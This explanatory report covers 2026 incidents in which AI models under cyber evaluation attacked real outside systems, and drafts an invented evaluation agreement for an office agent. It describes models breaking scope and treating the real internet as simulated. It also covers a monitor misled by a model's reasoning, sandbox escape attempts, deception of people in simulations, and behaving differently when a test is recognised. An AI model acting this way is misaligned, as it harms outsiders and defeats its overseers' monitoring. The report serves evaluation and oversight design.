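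An agent's instructions also affect whether it stays in scope. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the prompt and surrounding software that its customers get, and attacks on out-of-scope systems became more than 100 times rarer. The experiments changed both together, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

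In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. (The harness is the software that runs the evaluation.) The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet, so they treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat reassured by the newest of the three models, the only one that stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

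In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It had now found two kinds of misconduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic also said that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because its evidence was only what they had written.

Researchers showed the results of each action in the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without the surrounding story, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions during the run. The newest model's good behaviour was partly luck. When the researchers replayed its run from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

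The researchers then cut off the record of a run shortly before a harmful action, added or altered a piece of evidence, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the package site was real | It wrote that the site might be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often |
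| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated site to use instead |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the company was years old | It continued to access the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read pages or data |
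| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

Hints that a system was real had little effect on either model, but telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked authorisation had a large effect. This suggests that whether a target is real is the wrong question to leave to a model. A penetration tester's targets are nearly always real, so the tester has to ask who gave permission. Opus 4.7 rarely checked this. When researchers interrupted it and asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

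These percentages should be read with some caution because each replay began with a long record of the model's earlier attacks, which may have made it more likely to continue. Also, other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check all of their grades by hand. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

### Anthropic's rules for partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. On 31 August it said that the evaluations had resumed, and published practices that it had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt. Anthropic follows the same practices itself, and most of them have a counterpart in penetration testing.

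| Anthropic's rule | Counterpart in a penetration test |
|---|---|
| Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Confirming who owns each target before attacking it |
| Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision | Testing the barriers around a payment network, as PCI DSS requires |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | No close counterpart |
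| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | The target list and exclusions on the signed page |
| Word boundaries as instructions | The list of forbidden methods |
| Monitor the run live, and end it if the model leaves the scope | Emergency contacts, daily meetings and stop conditions |

The simplest rule is about wording, and it would have changed every prompt in the four incidents. Anthropic now wants prompts to use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction applies whatever the model finds. When a model had been told it had no access and then got online anyway, it could reconcile the two by concluding that the internet it had found was fake. Tarn's page also used an instruction, to leave the payroll database alone, rather than a claim that the database was out of reach.

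A human tester can read the scope once and remember it for a fortnight, but an AI agent starts each run afresh, so every prompt must repeat the scope. Even within one run, the effect of a reminder may fade. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope just before a harmful action, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Some of these runs lasted more than 1,800 actions. The model might follow a scope more reliably if it reads it before doing anything wrong rather than in the middle of an attack, but the experiment didn't test this.

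A live monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning, and that reasoning can mislead it. Anthropic took an existing monitor that reviews runs afterwards and tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the internal research model's incident, however, the monitor flagged nothing from the actions alone, and caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A monitor therefore probably needs to judge the actions both on their own and together with the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch behaviour of this kind.

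AISI is making similar changes. Its agents will no longer get internet access by default, and staff will have to justify granting it. AISI is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution. Neither organisation has ruled out internet access, since a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker. Anthropic will consider allowing it for unreleased models if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

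Surprisingly, Anthropic's list doesn't include a working way for the agent to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. When researchers gave the internal research model permission to give up, it always did so soon after losing its target, but only 40% of the time later, when it was considering whether the internet was real. Tarn's tester could phone someone at any hour and stop. An agent may need a similar way to stop even if the evaluator has checked the task, because a target can fail during the run.

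### Is stating the scope enough?

Anthropic simulated its incidents to see how its models would behave from the start of such a task. The prompt stated a scope, but a deliberate error in the set-up left the only solution outside it. Another AI model stood in for the internet. Researchers counted the runs in which the tested model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system.

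Anthropic found that Mythos 5 went outside a clearly stated scope in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The newer models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but Mythos 5 may have been unusually bad, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models precisely. The results also vary with the situation. In a separate set of tasks that a model could not finish without probing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did.

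The figures probably exaggerate how often this would happen in practice, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so breaking the rules arguably hurt nobody. But Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. An evaluator needs the model to follow the scope whether the situation is simulated or real, because neither the evaluator nor the model can be certain which it is.

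A human tester has other reasons to stay in scope. Attacking the wrong company can lead to a criminal charge, and the two testers in Iowa spent a night in jail even though they had a letter of authorisation. A tester who ignores exclusions will also lose clients. Nobody can jail a model, and it has no career to protect. Human testers can also ask when they are unsure, as Tarn's tester did about the stray copy of the booking site. The models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours without a human taking a turn, so they had nobody to ask.

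Training has to provide some of the restraint that law and reputation provide for people. In some of Anthropic's training tasks, a legitimate obstacle blocks the solution, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of these tasks showed much less biased reasoning than the released model. This is encouraging, but the measure was again a simulated test, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

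### The regulatory response

Law and reputation still affect the companies that run the models. The European Commission's new powers under the AI Act took effect three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that loss of control and cyber offence were among the "systemic risks" the Commission said the rules would cover. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

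On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and on how well people can monitor them, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks on outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

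*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the two companies' replies. It has also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, since all the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. The exemption looks strongest for the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI sells to customers in a version with more safeguards. Anthropic likewise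 describes some of the models in its incidents as production models.

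## What would a scoping agreement for an AI evaluation contain?

Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding about whether the test machines were online. One line in a signed agreement might have exposed it. The example agreement in this section is invented, like Tarn Freight's, as are its companies, prices and dates. Larkfield, the developer that sells a chat assistant, is about to release Porter, an agent that answers office email, files documents and pays small invoices. Thirty pilot customers already use it. Larkfield wants to advertise that Porter "rarely takes unauthorised actions", and hires an evaluation firm, Wexcombe, to test that claim from 11 January to 19 February 2027.

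### Turning "rarely" into a claim

Nobody can test "rarely", because Larkfield could call almost any result rare. The newest official guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, since the definition limits what they can claim.

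Larkfield and Wexcombe settle on the claim that in fewer than 1% of ordinary office tasks, Porter takes an action that neither the user's request nor the customer's settings allow. An action is anything that sends, changes, deletes, buys or discloses something. It can still be unclear whether an action is authorised, for example if a user asks Porter to free up space in a folder and it also empties the recycle bin. The two sides classify 40 such cases before the first run, when neither knows which answer would help it.

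An agent that did nothing would have a perfect score, so Wexcombe will also report how many tasks Porter finishes. It will separately count the unauthorised actions that Porter attempts but a filter blocks. These blocked actions don't harm the customer, but they show what Porter would do if the filter failed.

### How many runs the claim needs

Tarn's testers priced their work in days per target, but a claim about a rate requires a number of runs, each of which is one attempt at one task.

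Suppose Porter oversteps with probability p in each run, and no run affects another. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs support the claim that p is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%.

A handful of runs is weak evidence that an agent stays in scope. In AISI's test with open internet access, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). At that rate, there is about a 43% chance that none of ten runs would go out of scope.

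Requiring 300 clean runs would also be hard on an honest developer. If Porter's true rate were 0.5%, half the rate Larkfield admits to, it would complete 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. With 3,000 independent runs, Wexcombe could find up to 20 failures and still support "below 1%", and an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to weigh this kind of statistical power against their budget.

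Wexcombe has three people for 30 working days, or 90 person-days. Keeping the 20% margin that PTES recommends leaves 75 to plan.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Building the sandbox and checking it | 10 |
| Writing 300 tasks, ten a day, and confirming that each has a permitted solution | 30 |
| Checking the automated grader | 5 |
| Reading records of runs | 12 |
| Trying to provoke unauthorised actions | 8 |
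| Writing the report and correcting errors | 10 |
| Margin | 15 |
| **Total** | **90** |

At $1,500 a day, the labour costs $135,000. Each run costs $5 in computing, so 3,000 runs add $15,000. The total of $150,000 is half the lower end of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit of one system. That amount is plausible for a test of a single claim.

Writing 3,000 different tasks would take 300 person-days, while repeating a task takes comparatively little work, so Wexcombe writes 300 tasks and has Porter attempt each one ten times.

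### Why 3,000 runs may be worth fewer

Ten attempts at the same task are correlated. If the first attempt always predicted the other nine, Wexcombe would learn no more from the 3,000 runs than from 300. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, the usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.1, leaving the equivalent of about 1,580 independent runs and an upper bound of 0.19%. Larkfield had hoped to advertise one in 1,000 but settles for one in 100, because a clean result would support that even if the repeats added nothing, provided the 300 tasks differ from one another.

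The allowance of 20 failures also depends on the failures being spread across many tasks. If all 20 came from two tasks, a cautious analysis would count them as two failures in 300, giving an upper bound of about 2.1%, which is too high to support the claim.

A run can also affect later runs through what it leaves behind, as when AISI's later agents found accounts that an earlier agent had created. To prevent this, each of Porter's runs starts from a fresh copy of the simulated office.

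Mixing models causes a different error. AISI's 8.2% is an average over seven models, and it matches none of their individual rates. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. That is only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Porter could have the same problem if Larkfield sent easy requests to a smaller model, so the agreement requires one model throughout.

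More runs do not help if Porter behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this ability could undermine the assessments required under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Suppose Porter recognised a third of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those. The other 2,000 clean runs would still support "below 0.15%" for real use. If it recognised all of them, 3,000 clean runs would show only how Porter behaves when it recognises a test. Wexcombe can't be sure how many runs Porter recognises, because models don't always mention this in their reasoning. It will search Porter's reasoning for mentions of a test, and compare the results with records of Porter's everyday work in Larkfield's own offices. The comparison is rough, since Larkfield's staff may give Porter unusual tasks.

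Grading can also miss failures. Reading 3,000 records at 15 minutes each would take 94 working days, more than the whole project has, so an AI grader will read them all, and people will read whatever it flags plus 300 chosen at random. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. If Porter's failure rate were 0.5%, though, 300 random records would contain only one or two failures, too few to tell whether the grader notices them. Wexcombe will therefore also stage 100 unauthorised actions and mix their records in with the real ones. If the grader caught 80 of the 100, then 3,000 independent runs with none flagged would support a failure rate "below 0.125%" instead of "below 0.1%".

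Wexcombe has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because an evaluator who restarted the count after each failure would eventually get 300 clean runs in a row from almost any agent.

### What Wexcombe tests and what it leaves out

The agreement identifies Porter by the digital fingerprint of its model file, and an annex lists the hidden instructions, tools, filters and settings. The annex includes even small settings because they can affect the results. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that repeating an evaluation may reveal surprising sensitivity to minor changes in the prompt, and that results can also depend on the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

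Hurel and colleagues observe that pre-release evaluators typically test development checkpoints, which may differ slightly from the version customers get. Larkfield must therefore tell Wexcombe if the version it releases in March differs from the one in the annex, and Wexcombe may publish the difference.

Larkfield asks for three exclusions. The phone app is unfinished, which is an ordinary reason to leave it out. Larkfield also wants to exclude emails containing an attacker's hidden instructions for Porter, because another firm is testing those, and Wexcombe reluctantly agrees. Customers will receive such emails whether or not anyone has finished testing them, so this exclusion has to appear in the same sentence as the finding. Larkfield gives no reason for excluding a more powerful version of Porter that only its engineers use, and Wexcombe will state in its report that Larkfield refused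 access.

Wexcombe wants access to Porter's full reasoning, the ability to turn the filters on and off, Larkfield's own test results and a list of known problems. Thirty working days is long by current standards. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

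### Keeping the test away from strangers

Porter's job is to send emails and pay bills, so if the sandbox failed, it could send real money to a real supplier. Wexcombe can't ask permission from everyone Porter might contact if it got out. Every recipient and bank account in the tasks is therefore fictitious, and Wexcombe checks before each batch that the sandbox has no route to the internet. If Porter reaches an outsider anyway, the two companies must tell that person or organisation within 24 hours and pay for any repairs. Larkfield's lawyers object to the promise to pay because it has no upper limit. Their objection is reasonable, but a cap would leave any cost above it with somebody who never agreed to the test.

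Porter's instructions prohibit it from contacting anything outside the simulated office, in line with Anthropic's rules for its cybersecurity partners. The instructions also include a command Porter can use to abandon a task, and Wexcombe checks that command in advance.

The PTES questionnaire asks what testers should do after breaking into a machine, such as whether they should try to go further. Wexcombe needs a similar rule for when Porter oversteps. If the action stays inside the sandbox, the run continues. Ending it at once would be safest, but would not show whether Porter reports its mistake or hides it. If Porter tries to reach anything outside the sandbox, a live monitor ends the run and pauses all the others. The same happens after any serious alert that nobody can explain within 30 minutes.

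Wexcombe must telephone Larkfield the same day if it finds something that puts the pilot customers at risk. Unlike Tarn, which has one booking site, Larkfield can copy Porter, so it repairs the version its customers use and leaves the tested copy unchanged. If Larkfield insisted on updating the tested copy after 1,200 clean runs, the remaining 1,800 runs would be the only evidence about the new version. Even if those runs were all clean and independent, the bound would be 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

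### The agreement

In the last column of this draft, "copied" means ordinary security or bank testing already has nearly the same clause, and "adapted" means the purpose is the same but the content had to change.

| Clause | What Larkfield and Wexcombe agree | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Porter takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1% of ordinary office tasks; definitions and 40 classified cases in the annex | New |
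| Version | The model file with the listed fingerprint; instructions, tools, filters and temperature as in the annex; no switching to another model | Adapted |
| Exclusions | Phone app: unfinished. Hidden instructions in emails: another firm is testing them. Engineers' version: Larkfield refused access | Copied |
| Access | Full reasoning, filters on or off, internal test results, known problems; logins expire weekly and renew until the work ends | Adapted |
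| Runs | 300 tasks, ten attempts each; Wexcombe discards a run only if the sandbox crashes and Porter did not cause it | New |
| Methods | Allowed: misleading files, broken tools, impatient users. Forbidden: real personal data, attacks on Larkfield's servers | Adapted |
| Third parties | Fictitious recipients only; notice within 24 hours and payment for repairs if Porter reaches anyone else | New |
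| Stop and restart | Pause everything if Porter tries to leave the sandbox or a serious alert stays unexplained for 30 minutes; both test leads must sign before a restart | Adapted |
| Contacts | Two people on each side, reachable day and night; eight named Larkfield engineers may answer any question about Porter without clearing it first | Adapted |
| Urgent findings | A telephone call the same day; Larkfield tells the affected customers | Copied |
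| Changes of scope | A written addition that both sides sign; the report lists requests that either side refused | Copied |
| Interests and fee | Wexcombe's staff disclose ties to Larkfield and its competitors; Larkfield pays the whole fee before the first run | Adapted |
| Publication | Wexcombe controls the text; Larkfield has ten working days to correct facts and to redact customer data, trade secrets or security details; redactions lapse after a year | New |
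| Validity | The finding lapses on 19 August 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools or filters change materially or Porter causes a serious incident | Adapted |

A penetration tester reports to the client, but the people who need this report are Larkfield's customers. The wording on publication borrows from METR, which had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its acceleration assessment and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Wexcombe will have the same right. Wexcombe won't accept the arrangement used for METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, which let Anthropic edit the summary before METR approved the final text. It is still fair to give the developer a chance to correct mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this as long as it doesn't give the company undue influence over the conclusions.

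The report must also explain the evaluation's purpose. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to specify why they developed an evaluation and which contexts its results apply to. For Porter, the context is ordinary office tasks, in English, on a desktop computer. A hospital that wanted Porter to handle prescriptions would learn very little from the result.

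The fee clause goes further than PTES, which lists paying half the fee upfront as one option. A penetration tester paid half upfront can still lose the rest by annoying the client. Full prepayment removes that pressure, though Wexcombe may still hope that Larkfield will hire it again.

### What the published standards require

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes what its member companies do or are considering, and explicitly does not prescribe standards. It distinguishes three purposes: confirming the developer's own results, testing the developer's claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Wexcombe mostly tests claims independently.

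The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has published two sets of minimum conditions. The first is AEF-1, a standard and checklist from December 2025, according to *Governance* by Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the forum. The second, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an open letter about evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

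| Subject | Frontier Model Forum | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Part of the documents for a review of safety arguments | Not covered | Define it before testing |
| Version | A near-identical one for repeating tests, a representative one for new tests | Not covered | Test conditions should resemble real use |
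| Exclusions | Be open about limitations | Disclose the terms of the evaluation | Acknowledge what the definition leaves out |
| Access | The minimum information necessary | The same as highly privileged employees | No section |
| Number of runs | Mentions statistical methods but gives no number | Not covered | Balance statistical power against cost |
| Harm to outsiders; when to stop | Not covered | Protects outsiders' data, but has no stop conditions | No section |
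| Independence | Independent judgement | No ownership by developers, other significant business with them, or payment that depends on findings | No section |
| Publication | Leaves rules on sharing findings to future work | Evaluator has editorial control; redactions are limited in kind and time | Put the objectives in the report |
| Expiry | Notes that a review may miss later changes | Not covered | No section |

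The two forums differ most on access. The developers' report recommends giving evaluators as little information as the job allows, while the evaluators' letter calls for as much as the company's own risk staff have. Each side wants what suits it. The developers' principle is adequate for testing one claim about one product if the evaluator decides what information is necessary, but it would be a poor fit for an investigation of the whole company.

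Larkfield falls short of the letter's standard. It has one evaluator, where the letter calls for several with different expertise, and it hasn't promised not to retaliate over an unflattering result. Larkfield would lose little by promising not to sue Wexcombe, and the agreement should include that promise. A second evaluator would roughly double the price of a six-week test, and makes more sense for a permanent team inside the company.

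The official guide fits Porter's evaluation less well than its date suggests. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. Porter's evaluation tests how an agent tends to behave. The guide says that many of its practices also suit agents, and refers readers elsewhere for matters such as setting up a sandbox. AISI describes it as the network's first guidance document, so later ones may cover what it leaves out.

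European rules are still developing. According to the guide, the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must measure what it appears to measure, the result must hold outside the test, and somebody else must be able to repeat it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts for a July workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The Commission's report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, followed.

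Stop conditions are the most surprising omission, given the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's rules for its partners include them, but those are one company's rules for cybersecurity tests. An office agent with a payment account, such as Porter, could also harm a stranger, even though it isn't a hacking tool.

### Would this become a checklist?

With 14 clauses, the agreement may lead both sides to treat it as a checklist. Brundage and colleagues list avoiding a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Larkfield could follow every clause here and still use the result to reassure customers about hidden instructions in emails, a risk that Wexcombe did not test.

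AEF-1 shows how this can happen. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1's roughly 19 pages with the page or so on conflicts of interest that medical journal editors use, and argues that the longer document misses more conflicts. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

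That is a good argument against a badly worded question but a weaker one against having a checklist. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the example, so readers could learn about the talks despite the "No". AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Wexcombe's form asks about the past 48 months and any job offers, then asks an open question about what else a sceptical customer would want to know. People can dodge an open question too, but someone negotiating a salary with Larkfield could not truthfully answer "nothing".

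Checklists are most useful for things that somebody might forget and anyone can verify, such as whether the sandbox is offline, and much less useful for finding unexpected behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum notes that adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses that testing to a prior agreement might miss. Wexcombe therefore has eight days to provoke Porter without a script, and may spend its 15-day margin following up anything odd. It needs Larkfield's signature only to go beyond the listed version, methods or exclusions. It will report what it finds in those days separately from the 3,000 runs, because tasks designed to make Porter fail can't show how often it fails in ordinary use.
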